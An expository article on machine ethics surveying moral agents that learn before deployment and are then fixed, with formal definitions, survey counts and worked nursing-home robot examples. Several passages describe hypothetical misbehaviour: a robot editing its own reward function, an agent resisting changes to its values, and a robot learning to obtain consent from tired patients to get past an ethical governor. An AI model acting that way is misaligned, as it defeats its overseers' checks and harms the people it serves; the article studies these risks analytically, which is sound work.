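# Artificial Moral Agents That Learn Before Deployment and Are Then Fixed

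## What it means to train a moral agent and then fix its behaviour

Machine ethics studies how to make machines' own decisions morally acceptable, whereas earlier work on ethics and technology mostly dealt with what people do with machines. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its publications range from essays on what a machine ought to do to prototypes that choose between actions. Some prototypes follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn their moral behaviour from examples, rewards or human judgements, and in many of these the designers then stop the learning and let the system act on what it has learned.

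Training a system and then fixing its behaviour is an ordinary way to build software. In ethics it invites an objection, because moral norms change while a machine is in use, and a machine that has stopped learning may end up acting on outdated ones. But a machine that kept learning might change too, perhaps in ways nobody wanted, and stopping the learning before deployment prevents this.

### Moral agents, by level and by method

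A machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it acts or advises is usually called an artificial moral agent. Here, the term does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. Because philosophers disagree about what an agent is, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) prefer the term "ethical machines" in their survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*.

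Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four levels of ethical agent, which he had first set out a year earlier. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is designed with safety or security in mind, such as a cash machine that must hand out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, but also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor thought machine ethicists should aim to build explicit ethical agents, and most of the systems discussed here are attempts to build them.

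Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that his levels do not help an engineer tell one design from another. The scale is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed it against the European Union's AI Act. For the present question, its main limitation is that it puts an explicit ethical agent at the same level whether the agent goes on learning for years or never changes again.

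*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) offers a different classification, by design method. A top-down designer programs a principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative, as rules. Engineers can sometimes prove that such a machine stays within its rules, but the rules may clash. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) gives the example of a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, when one rule requires it to protect a hospital and another requires it to protect an arsenal. A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn from data or experience. GenEth, a system described in the same paper, derives a logical formula from ethicists' decisions in sample situations, and the formula then determines the machine's action in each new situation. Hybrid designs combine the two methods by having the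 machine learn within a framework of rules.

The question of when learning stops applies only to bottom-up and hybrid machines, because a purely top-down machine never learns. Its knowledge is also fixed, though, and Chaput and colleagues consider it a drawback that such a machine cannot follow changes in society's ethical consensus.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Several of the learning systems use reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that earlier reviews of machine ethics tended to leave out reinforcement learning, because studies using it became common only in the last few years.

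This section uses a robot that helps look after patients in a nursing home to explain the four terms readers need. Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* mentions robots for the elderly as machines that may face ethical dilemmas in everyday situations. Many such dilemmas involve privacy. For example, when a patient refuses lunch or stays in bed all morning, the robot can tell the nurse on duty, tell both the nurse and the patient's family, or tell no one.

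The state is what the robot knows about its situation, including the room, the hour, what the patient has eaten and what the patient's file contains. The action is the option the robot chooses. The reward is a number the robot receives after acting, and the reward function is the rule that produces that number. Suppose that nurses and patients grade the robot's choices during training, and the reward function turns their grades into rewards. The robot learns only how much reward its action received, not which action was correct, so it has to discover better actions by trying them. The policy is the mapping from what the robot observes to what it does, and training is a search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

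In a moral application, the reward function encodes the ethical standard. Chaput and colleagues therefore treat a change in society's norms as a change in the reward function, and the designer has to consider whether the policy can adapt to the new one.

### A formal definition of freezing

Let θ stand for everything the system learned: the weights of a neural network, say, or the formula that GenEth derived. The policy that results from θ is π_θ. While the system learns, an update rule U takes the present parameters and the latest experience and produces new parameters. The system follows a learn-then-freeze design if there is a time T, no later than deployment, such that

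θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), experience(t)) for t < T

θ(t) = θ(T) for all t ≥ T.

Deployment means use outside the training process. Many machine-ethics prototypes were never deployed, so for them T comes before the test. If there is no such T, and U keeps changing θ for as long as the system is in use, the system is a continual learner.

In *Position*, a paper from outside machine ethics, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this design the train-then-fix paradigm. They trace it through the history of reinforcement learning, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They also show that learning can end without anyone switching it off. Their example is a neural network with 64 parameters, which are adjusted in small steps after each experience. If the step size shrinks towards zero, the parameters settle on final values and the network stops learning. The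 network never settles if a further procedure keeps tuning the step size so that it never reaches zero.

It is easy to read too much into the word "frozen". The definition holds the mapping constant, and the same mapping gives different outputs for different inputs. Suppose that one entry in the nursing-home robot's state is c, which equals 1 if the patient has agreed that the family may hear about missed meals and 0 if not. After training, the robot's policy might be:

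π_θ(inform family | missed meal, c = 1) = 0.95

π_θ(inform family | missed meal, c = 0) = 0.01

On Monday a patient has c = 1, and the robot almost certainly tells her daughter about the missed lunch. On Tuesday she withdraws her consent, a nurse changes the entry, and the robot does not tell the family, although its parameters are the same as on Monday. The moral effect of an unchanged program can also get worse. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor gives the example of a program that stores years as two digits and so mistakes dates after 2000 for earlier ones. It does good until the end of the century and harm afterwards, even though its code stays the same.

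How much counts as "the mapping" is partly a matter of choice, as Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make clear. They define an agent as a function λ from its whole history h of actions and observations to the probabilities of its next action. They then fix a set of simpler agents, the basis, and describe learning as switching from one member of the basis to another as experience comes in. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history h, there is a member λ_B of the basis such that

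λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′)

for every further history h′ that can follow. A continual learner is one that never reaches such a point. The same agent can be a continual learner relative to one basis and not relative to another.

Suppose the robot has fixed weights and a diary that it consults before acting. Whether it ever settles on one policy then depends on the basis. If the basis contains only policies that depend on the present moment, each important diary entry moves the robot from one policy to another, and it may never settle if the diary keeps changing its conduct. If the basis contains policies that also take the diary as input, the robot settled on one of them when training ended. To the objection that this dependence makes the definition empty, Abel and colleagues reply that designers rarely have a free choice of basis, because it is largely determined by the architecture they are able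 to build. In what follows, θ covers the learned weights or rules, and anything the system merely stores and looks up counts as memory.

Whether a machine loses anything when it stops learning depends on its task. Behdin and colleagues grant that nobody could improve the win rate of a checkers program that has provably solved the game. At the other extreme, Abel and colleagues placed two simple learning agents in a world that switched at random among ten tasks, with a probability of one in a thousand at each step. The agent that kept its step size constant earned more reward on average than the one whose step size shrank to zero. They rightly call the result unsurprising, since they built the world so that no fixed policy could be best.

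### Five ways a robot's behaviour can change after deployment

Suppose the nursing-home robot learned its policy when patients were content for their families to hear about missed meals and bad nights. A year after it enters service, patients regard such reports as an intrusion and expect the robot to tell only a nurse unless they have agreed otherwise. The robot's conduct could change, for better or worse, in five ways.

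New input is the simplest way to change what the fixed robot does. The nurses ask every patient about consent and enter the answers in the files, and the robot stops informing the families of patients whose files now show c = 0 instead of c = 1. This works because someone foresaw that consent might matter and made it an input to the policy. If no patient in the training data had refused, the robot's response to c = 0 would be unpredictable.

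Stored memory requires less foresight. The robot records that the patient in room 12 was upset when her son heard about her lunch, and the next time it finds the record and doesn't tell him. Chaput and colleagues describe a similar hybrid system by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, which proposes an action and searches its database for a similar case. If the action counted as ethical in that case, the system performs it; if it counted as unethical, the system looks for another action. If no case is close enough, it acts, uses a neural network to evaluate the consequences, and stores the verdict. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to specify when a verdict carries over to a new case, such as whether an objection to a report about lunch also covers a report about a fall. The boundary between memory and learning is also uncertain. Behdin and colleagues allow that a model that adapts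 to the text in front of it can in principle count as a continual learner, with the text as part of its internal state, but they leave open whether a limited span of text is enough.

A developer update replaces θ from outside. The manufacturer collects fresh grades from patients, retrains the robot and installs the result. Moor described something like this in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, where he wrote that machines short of full ethical agency could be "repaired or reprogrammed". Chaput and colleagues expect that a change of norms would probably require a new dataset and training from scratch for GenEth, and for a system by Wu and Lin that rewards resemblance to average human behaviour. Some designers want updates to be difficult. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) presents Genet, a model for writing down the ethical theory that a user holds.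 The paper treats any revision as a new theory, because a slight alteration can lead to drastically different moral conclusions. Changing one property can mean four more deaths in the trolley problem, the stock case of one life against five. The designers deliberately left out any way to record how a theory evolves.

Under continual learning, U is still running, so the robot's behaviour can change without anyone installing an update. Patients' complaints lower the reward, and over some weeks the robot stops informing families. This differs from a developer update in who decides when and how θ changes. Behdin and colleagues say that people decide the timing when they trigger retraining from outside, while retraining that the system triggers by its own rule can amount to genuine continual learning. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) included "Continuous Learning" among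 the properties he used to compare systems, arguing that social mores change and a long-lived machine has to adapt to the people around it.

The cause of the change matters. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies such problems by two properties, the scope of the change and what drives it. If the patients changed their minds after reading about a data leak elsewhere, the robot faces an external change of standard, which its own actions did not cause. But the robot may also contribute to the change. If it reports on everybody every day, it could wear patients down until they stop complaining. Complaints fall, reward rises, and U strengthens the habit of reporting. This is self-influenced value change, in which an agent's actions help change its own values. Behdin and colleagues describe the first half of this loop in recommendation systems,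 which alter users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting the same kind of content.

In self-modification, the robot alters its own goals, policy or learning procedure, or those of a successor. A continual learner changes θ, but it cannot change the learning procedure its designers chose or the standard by which that procedure measures success. Suppose the robot can edit its own software and plan several steps ahead. If it works out that complaints reduce its score, it could edit the reward function so that complaints no longer count. Or, if the home asks it to configure next year's model, it could pass on a preference for reporting that the patients have since rejected. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, hold that an agent with this power needs goals that it would not wish to rewrite. There is now a body of formal theory on this condition.

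A learn-then-freeze design rules out continual learning and any self-modification that would change the robot's parameters, θ. The robot can still receive new input, use stored memory and get developer updates, so it may keep up with changes in its patients if its memory contains the right entries or the manufacturer updates it when needed.

### The charge against machine ethics

With these terms in place, the objection to learn-then-freeze design in machine ethics takes the following form.

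1. Most machine-ethics systems that learn moral behaviour stop learning before anyone uses them.
2. The hard problems of keeping a machine's values stable arise only when learning or self-alteration continues.
3. Machine ethicists nevertheless present their field as one that deals with learning.

The conclusion is that machine ethicists claim to handle moral learning without having faced the part of it that is hard.

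No publication makes the whole argument. Its premises come from writers with different purposes, some of whom would accept one premise and have no opinion on the others.

Chaput and colleagues come closest to supporting the claim that learning stops before use. They call adaptation to changing ethics an under-studied challenge in machine ethics and say that neither GenEth nor Wu and Lin's system accounts for long-term adaptation. In Nallur's comparison of ten approaches, they find one that learns continuously. Strictly, they are criticising what designers failed to consider. If a paper doesn't discuss adaptation, the system's learning may end at a definite T, or the researchers may not have raised the question. Behdin and colleagues say more explicitly that agents stop learning once deployed, but they are writing about reinforcement learning in general.

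Shulman and colleagues come closest to the idea that the hard problems begin with continued change. They argue that much discussion in machine ethics silently assumes that certain features of a moral agent's situation will stay the same. One assumption is that humans design artificial moral agents, which "cannot alter their own architectures". Without it, they argue, designers face the new problem of building an agent whose goals survive its own power to rewrite them. Another assumption is that designers can test an agent in surroundings much like those in which it will work. They warn that when an agent's knowledge, environment or capabilities change, a motivational system that used to produce benign behaviour may produce catastrophe, even if the system itself has not changed. They do not discuss systems that learn first and are then fixed, and they do not claim that the hard problems begin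 only with continued change.

*Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018) makes a criticism related to the charge, but about how a machine learns rather than the early end of its learning. It treats mechanisms for moral change as a further challenge beyond choosing which values to put into a machine. It credits reinforcement learning with being compatible with changing values, but faults it for missing an asymmetry in how moral change may work in humans.

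Machine ethicists often describe their work in terms of teaching and learning. Wallach and Allen (2009) subtitled *Moral machines* "Teaching Robots Right from Wrong". Anderson and Anderson wrote in *Robot Be Good* that it was time autonomous machines "learned how to behave ethically". In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they reported that a machine could, in a limited domain, abstract an ethical principle from examples of correct judgements and then use it to guide its own behaviour. These descriptions all fit a machine that learns once and then acts on what it learned. Wallach and Allen explain their subtitle as meaning that robots need to become capable of factoring moral considerations into their decisions, which leaves open whether the teaching is ever supposed to end.

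## What machine ethicists say about learning and what surveys of their systems record

### What learning was meant to achieve

Machine ethics did not begin with learning. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen recalled that he and Gary Varner had first asked whether a machine could compute ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. That question later became the top-down approach of *Moral machines*. Wallach wrote in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007) that a 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser introduced the term "artificial moral agent". In 2005, *Artificial morality* described the field's aim as designing agents that act as if they were moral agents. A machine could act this way whether or not it was still learning.

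Learning became attractive because designers cannot foresee everything. Wallach argued that when a simple machine works in a narrow setting, its designer may be able to list every option it will face and program a response to each. Machines with more autonomy will face situations outside any such list, so they will need what he called "functional morality", the capacity to assess a moral challenge and respond to it. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* likewise argues that a robot likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate needs some method of evaluating courses of action. But this capacity does not depend on continued learning, since a fixed policy may generalise well from its training.

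Bottom-up design was one way to build the capacity. In Wallach's description, the engineer creates an environment where an agent explores courses of action and is rewarded for morally praiseworthy behaviour. Nobody defines in advance what is moral, and the goal, if there is one, "functions more as an ideal to be discovered". His models for this were evolution, Aristotle's emphasis on experience, and Piaget's and Kohlberg's theories of development. Yale Scientific, reporting his views, compared the process to the way children get a sense of right and wrong from their social surroundings. The comparison doesn't settle when a machine's learning should end, since many people keep revising their moral views after childhood.

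Wallach also suggested that if engineers could take one system through a moral education, they might copy its software instead of educating every other machine. This comes close to learn-then-freeze design, although he does not say whether the copies would go on learning. He writes that when people build a system from the bottom up, the learning can also be the engineer's: if the system fails to perform as designed, they adjust its control architecture, refine its parameters and add components. In another piece from the same year, Wallach (2007) lists an engineer's fine-tuning among the inspirations for bottom-up approaches. Once a machine is in service, changes of this kind are developer updates, so a bottom-up machine could improve for years without learning anything in use.

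Muntean and Howard are more definite about what learning should produce. In their proposal, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the agent uses data on typical human behaviour and a set of dispositional traits to learn to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation it is supposed to "predict a behavior consistent with the training set". If people later came to behave differently, an agent that did this would need new data before it could follow them.

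DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, lists adaptive learning among the components a machine needs to become a moral agent, along with a physical body, empathy in action and an orientation towards the good. Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, make adaptability one of three criteria for an artificial moral agent, next to interactivity and autonomy. But they explain adaptability as the ability to handle multiple and variable situations of differing complexity, which a fixed policy could also have. The nursing-home robot is adaptable in this sense if it copes with both missed meals and falls, even if its responses to them never change.

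The third premise of the charge, that machine ethicists present their field as one that deals with learning, is true in a limited sense. Wallach, Muntean and Howard present learning as a way for a machine to acquire moral competence, but they do not claim to have shown how it would keep that competence while it continued to learn among the people it serves.

### Warnings about machines that learn

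Machine ethicists have worried about learning since early in the field, mostly about what a machine will have learned by the end of its training. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a machine may learn the wrong rules or fail to extrapolate reliably to cases missing from its training data. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, object that designers have no control over what a bottom-up agent learns and decides in its environment. Wallach was unsure what goal an evolving moral agent should have, and thought evolution and learning were very slow even on fast computers. Stopping a machine's learning before deployment does not correct faulty rules, but it at least lets the designer look for them while they are not changing.

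In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur warns more specifically that agents that "learn on the job" could prevent ethical governors, or rules based on utility, from enforcing ethical behaviour. An ethical governor is a module that checks each action a machine proposes and blocks those that break a rule. Nallur adds that an autonomous agent might resist any change to its behaviour, or might encourage unethical changes to its own rules. He takes the point from a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong, who argued that an agent still learning its values may have reason to interfere with that learning.

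A governor could fail if the robot goes on learning. Suppose the nursing-home robot has a governor that blocks any message to the family unless the patient has consented, and the robot asks for consent itself. It might learn that tired patients agree more readily and start asking them late in the evening. More files would then show consent and the governor would let the messages through, so the robot would have learned to get around a rule that was still in force.

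Yet in the same article Nallur treats continuous learning as something any long-lived system must have. He mentions Armstrong's proposed remedy, a further function that governs how the agent may change its values. But his comparison of systems has a column for continuous learning and none for whether that learning is safe.

### Nallur's count of continuous learners

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* compares ten approaches on seven properties, including evaluation with users, evaluation by simulation and continuous learning. Only Armstrong's approach gets a "Yes" for continuous learning, while the other nine get a "No".

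This is limited support for the claim that machine-ethics systems stop learning, because most of the nine never learned moral behaviour. One is a robot that simulates the consequences of its plans and avoids those that would break Asimov's laws. Another checks an unmanned aircraft's plans against a ranking of ethical principles. A third applies rules taken from medical literature when it mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Going by Nallur's descriptions, seven of the ten approaches do not learn moral behaviour from cases or rewards, and are fixed in the same sense as any top-down machine.

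That leaves two working learners. One is an eldercare robot by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2019), which generalises from cases that ethicists have judged. The other is a reinforcement-learning agent by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), tested in simulation. Both get a "No". Even if Nallur had drawn them at random from all the learning systems in the field, two would be too few to support a general claim. Let p be the share of learning systems that go on learning in use. The chance that neither of two randomly drawn systems does so is

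(1 − p)²

and this stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 0.78. Two negative results are therefore compatible with a field in which three-quarters of the learning systems never stop. And Nallur did not draw at random. Vishwanath and colleagues describe his article as a qualitative analysis of selected prominent works, in contrast to a systematic review.

The single "Yes" for continuous learning goes to Armstrong's paper, which is theoretical, and Nallur records no user study, simulation or downloadable program for it. The table therefore contains no working machine that kept learning moral behaviour in use, and only two that could have.

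It is also unclear what a system must do to get a "Yes". Nallur explains why continuous learning matters but gives no test for it. The agent by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman shows the difficulty. In the text, he presents reinforcement learning as a technique that adjusts future behaviour through feedback from the environment, but in the table he describes the same agent as finding the ethical actions by solving a decision problem in which it sees only part of the state of the world. A "No" might mean that the researchers stopped the learning on purpose, or only that they ended the experiment once they had solved the problem they had set.

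Nallur's definition also combines two needs that a designer might meet separately. The system must keep up with a community's mores as they change, and it must work in different communities. He expects the issue to become significant in the second case, since most systems do not yet stay in use long enough for changing mores to matter. But a manufacturer could meet that need by training a separate version for each community and fixing it before deployment. Nallur suggests in his conclusion that a machine could handle different contexts by updating its credence, or degree of confidence, in different ethical theories, which is a much narrower change than learning new moral behaviour.

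### Surveys without a category for learning in use

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. For each machine, they recorded the ethical theory behind it, how its designers approached and evaluated it, and technical features such as the type of technology, the form of the input, whether its code is available, and whether it explains its decisions. None of their categories covers whether a machine changes after training.

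The nearest item is feedback. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of asking a user whether the output was the best one for the input, or whether the system was clear. A machine could collect such answers for its developers without learning from them. Fewer than 17 per cent of the machines allow feedback even in this loose sense, and almost all assume that the user cannot influence the output. This suggests that few machines learned from their users, but a machine can also learn from its own observations.

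Nine of the 48 machines in the survey use learning, either alone or combined with another technique. About 10 per cent of the papers rely on learning alone. Of the nine machines, two use reinforcement learning, three are built on neural networks, three derive rules from examples by inductive logic, and one uses a decision tree. The other machines never learned their ethics and depend mainly on logical reasoning, optimisation or comparison with past cases.

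Within the group of nine, the classification does not show which systems keep learning in use. It lists the system by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, which stores new verdicts as it acts, under neural networks together with an earlier system by Guarini, which does not. Armstrong's agent is the only continuous learner in Nallur's comparison, but Tolmeijer and colleagues list its technology under probabilistic reasoning and optimisation, with no mention of learning. Both labels are defensible, because an agent can revise its values by calculating probabilities. Still, anyone who searched the survey's learning categories for machines that keep learning would miss Armstrong's agent.

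The selection rules may also have removed some continual learners. Tolmeijer and colleagues left out simulations in which researchers watch ethics emerge among artificial agents, for example through an evolutionary algorithm without any validation. The agents in such simulations may never stop changing. The exclusion was reasonable for a survey of implementations, but it means the 48 machines are not a representative sample of everything that learns.

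Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed machine ethics papers on reinforcement learning published before 4 January 2024, so every system they covered learns. They sorted the papers by the component of the learning system that the researchers modified, the type of reinforcement learning, the ethical theory, the example used for testing and the kind of contribution. They also asked whose ethics the agent was meant to follow, but they did not record when learning stopped.

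The size of their sample is uncertain. They write in the introduction that they narrowed 605 search results down to 62 papers, but their account of the selection process ends with 48. The tables that sort the papers cite about fifty different works in total, which is closer to 48. The discrepancy matters little here, because nobody calculated a percentage that would depend on the sample size.

Vishwanath and colleagues' sample includes possible examples of continual learning. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf, Mattei and Rossi contributed three papers with the word "online" in their titles, and at least two concern ethical limits on film recommendations. They use bandit algorithms, simple reinforcement learners that choose repeatedly among options and revise their estimates as results come in. Vishwanath and colleagues sort these papers by component and type, like all the others, so their tables don't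 show whether any of the recommenders would keep learning with real viewers. They do note that some researchers require an agent to behave ethically during training as well as afterwards, and they treat this as a form of safe reinforcement learning. They have no label for researchers who require an agent to keep learning after training.

Vishwanath and colleagues consider it crucial that algorithms take in a variety of viewpoints and "evolve with changing times", so it is a little surprising that they did not look for this property in the systems they reviewed.

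The newer literature does not establish how many artificial moral agents learn. Reiter and colleagues reviewed 13 papers, ten of them published between 2017 and 2024, to compare arguments for and against building such agents. They prioritized philosophical and ethical work over technical implementations, so they could not count learning systems. They repeat the finding that users can hardly ever influence a system's output, but it comes from an earlier survey, so it is not new evidence about systems built since 2020.

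Vishwanath and Slavkovik discuss value change directly, but mainly as a problem for AI alignment, the neighbouring field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They write that human values change with time, technology and circumstances, so developers have to retrain their models, which takes new data, new evaluators, new measures of success and more energy. They also ask who should decide when an upgrade is due. When they compare the two fields, they list the need for continuous and prompt updates among the disadvantages of alignment. The disadvantages they list for machine ethics are the lack of agreement on moral theories and the failure of existing systems to implement those theories fully.

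This division is hard to defend for machines that learn their ethics from people. If ethicists changed their minds, GenEth's makers would face the same questions about new data and when to update the system. Vishwanath and Slavkovik expect an ethical machine to reflect on its past decisions and improve on them, but they say that current implementations, especially large ones, fall short of this. This admission from within the field counts against the suggestion that machine ethicists claim to have the problem under control.

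The lack of a category for learning after deployment shows that the surveyors did not treat it as one of the main ways in which systems differ. The category may also be missing because the original papers left this information out. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not classify machines by their degree of agency and autonomy, partly because researchers rarely discuss it and partly because it would have made the scheme confusing. Discussion of adaptation could well be rare too.

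A survey with no category for learning during use doesn't show whether its systems were fixed or kept learning. To find out, someone would have to check the individual papers to see whether the update rule was still running when the researchers tested each system.

### Prototypes and deployed systems

Even a complete count would be hard to apply to the first premise of the charge, which is about what happens before a system comes into use, because few of these systems seem to have come into use. None of the surveys records deployment directly. The closest measure is Nallur's column for user studies, which he describes as evaluation in actual human environments, and three of his ten approaches have a "Yes" there. He reports that MedEthEx, an early medical ethics adviser by the Andersons and Armen, was a proof of concept that nobody tested in place with human users.

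The systems in the larger survey were hardly closer to deployment. More than half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined include no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About three-quarters of the machines need a person to prepare the input by hand, and only about one in five has a user interface. A robot in a nursing home could not work if someone had to encode each patient's refusal as a row of numbers before it could respond.

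Systems that use reinforcement learning are still mostly tested in simple environments. Vishwanath and colleagues found many abstract grid worlds, a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical, and a game in which agents must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at one another. The most realistic examples they single out are two moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart electricity grids and one of financial markets. Reiter and colleagues likewise report that researchers generally test prototypes in controlled environments, without the unexpected dilemmas of real settings.

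The description "stopped learning before deployment" is accurate for a prototype of this kind but rather uninformative. The agent in the rubbish game may have stopped learning because its designers wanted a stable moral policy, or because the experiment was over. Only the first reason would involve a decision about how a moral agent should behave in use, and researchers have little reason to make that decision if their agent will never leave the grid world.

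## What the main learning systems learn, and what stays fixed afterwards

One has to look at each design to find out why a moral agent stopped learning. The six discussed here learn from very different material, from ethicists' verdicts on medical cases to points in a game, and a change in norms would cause problems in a different part of each.

### Rules induced from ethicists' verdicts

MedEthEx, the medical ethics adviser by the Andersons and Armen, deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. The designers scored each option on how far it satisfied or violated the duties to benefit the patient, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy. They gave the program a few such cases with ethicists' verdicts. MedEthEx worked out when one option should override the other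 by using inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule consistent with the examples. Under the resulting rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

GenEth applies the same technique to other domains. Suppose ethicists use it to train the nursing-home robot, which must choose between telling the family and telling only the nurse. For each case, let Δh be the advantage of telling the family as far as preventing harm goes, and Δp its advantage as far as privacy goes. The ethicists supply two cases in which the patient objects to the family hearing anything:

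missed lunch: Δh = 1, Δp = −2, tell only the nurse

serious fall: Δh = 3, Δp = −2, tell the family

The rule "tell the family if Δh is at least 2" fits both verdicts, but so does the same rule with a threshold of 3, because neither case has a Δh of 2. If a patient stops taking her medicine and Δh is 2, whether the robot tells the family depends on which threshold the program happened to pick. People can settle this by adding the case with a verdict and running the program again.

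Adding cases works well for filling gaps, but changing a norm is harder. Suppose the ethicists decide that the family should not hear even about a serious fall if the patient objects. They enter the fall again with the new verdict. The old case has the same numbers and the opposite verdict, so no rule over these two duties can fit both. Somebody has to delete the old case and look for others based on the same outdated view. If the new norm involves a duty that nobody had considered, such as one to the patient's roommate, someone must also score the old cases on it. This supports Chaput and colleagues' expectation that GenEth would probably need training from scratch, although in a narrow domain a few ethicists might do this in an afternoon.

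GenEth stops learning once it has found its rule, before any machine acts on it. This is a sensible place to stop because the rule is short enough for ethicists to read and dispute. The Andersons tested GenEth by comparing its choices with ethicists' choices, which measures agreement at the time of the test but cannot show how sound the rule will be later.

### Beliefs about a hidden ethical utility

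Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which an agent knows only part of the state of the world and keeps probabilities for the rest. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) describe the hidden part as including the ethical utility function, which determines how good each outcome is. The agent then finds out what is right in the same way as it would find out whether there is a fire behind a door.

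The researchers tried this on two small problems. In Armstrong's Cake or Death, an agent does not know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, but it can ask. In Burning Room, a robot has to decide whether to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. Wu and Lin object that both problems have few states and so do not closely resemble everyday life.

The nursing-home robot can illustrate what such an agent learns. Suppose it considers two utilities possible. Under u₁ families should hear about missed meals, and under u₂ they should not. After each answer from a patient, the robot revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

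b(u | answer) = P(answer | u) · b(u) / Σ P(answer | u′) · b(u′)

where the sum runs over both candidates u′. If the robot starts at 0.5 for each and nine answers in ten are accurate, three answers in favour of telling families bring its probability for u₁ to

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 0.999

Each question takes time, so at this point a robot that maximises expected utility will normally stop asking. If patients change their minds a year later, nothing prompts it to ask again. Even if a few patients volunteer their new view, a model that treats the utility as constant has to treat their answers as mistakes until enough of them accumulate.

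A designer could reduce this problem by adding to the model a small probability that the utility changes each month. The robot's certainty would then fade and it would start asking again. But it could still only move between u₁ and u₂. If patients came to think that families should hear about missed meals only after a week's delay, the robot could not learn that norm from any number of answers, because the designer never listed it.

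In the agent by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, the probabilities count as memory and everything else is fixed, including the candidate utilities and the mapping from beliefs to actions. This helps to explain why Nallur's table has a "No" for this agent under continuous learning and a "Yes" for Armstrong's. Wu and Lin similarly write that Armstrong's agent maximises a utility function that changes, whereas this one has a single problem to solve but is unsure which one it is.

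### Bonuses and penalties based on what people usually do

Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers from listing ethical rules. In their example, the designer of a shopping robot should only have to program the shopping, and the robot should learn from data on ordinary human behaviour to help a lost child or report a wet floor. The data need not come from people who are shopping, because Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever people are doing. Data on people wandering about are also much easier to collect than data on people performing the robot's exact task.

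The agent receives its ordinary task reward R plus a further term H, which depends on how its policy π differs from the human policy π_H that the researchers estimate from the data. They measure the difference in a state s by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_H(a|s) )

where the sum runs over the available actions. D is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. For an action a, the extra term is then

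H = −c_n · D, if the agent is likelier than people to do a, and people do a with a probability below τ_n

H = +c_p · D, if the agent is less likely than people to do a, and people do a with a probability above τ_p

H = 0 otherwise.

The constants c_n and c_p set the size of penalties and bonuses. Because the threshold τ_n is close to zero and τ_p is high, the agent may depart freely from average behaviour except where people almost never or almost always do something.

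The thresholds matter when a norm changes. Suppose human carers tell families about missed meals 98 per cent of the time, and the robot does so 40 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, D is about 1.68, so if c_p is 1, the robot gains 1.68 points for telling the family. Then suppose carers become more discreet and tell families only half the time. Neither threshold applies any more, so the bonus disappears and the robot's conduct depends on its task reward alone. The robot will start to lose points for telling families only when hardly any carer still does so, and until then it gets no moral guidance on the matter.

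Wu and Lin tested three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a room of ten by ten squares to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. Stepping on a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet, but the task reward covers only the milk and the number of steps. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can choose among them without taking extra steps. With the extra reward term, it learned to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones, with little effect on how fast it learned the task. It comforted more babies than the simulated humans did, because it planned a whole route while they reacted only to babies next to them.

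The other two tasks involve driving in traffic. In one, the agent learned to hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions or total reward. In the other, it had to pick up elderly people with dementia. It rescued many more of them than an agent without the extra term, but earned a slightly lower task reward.

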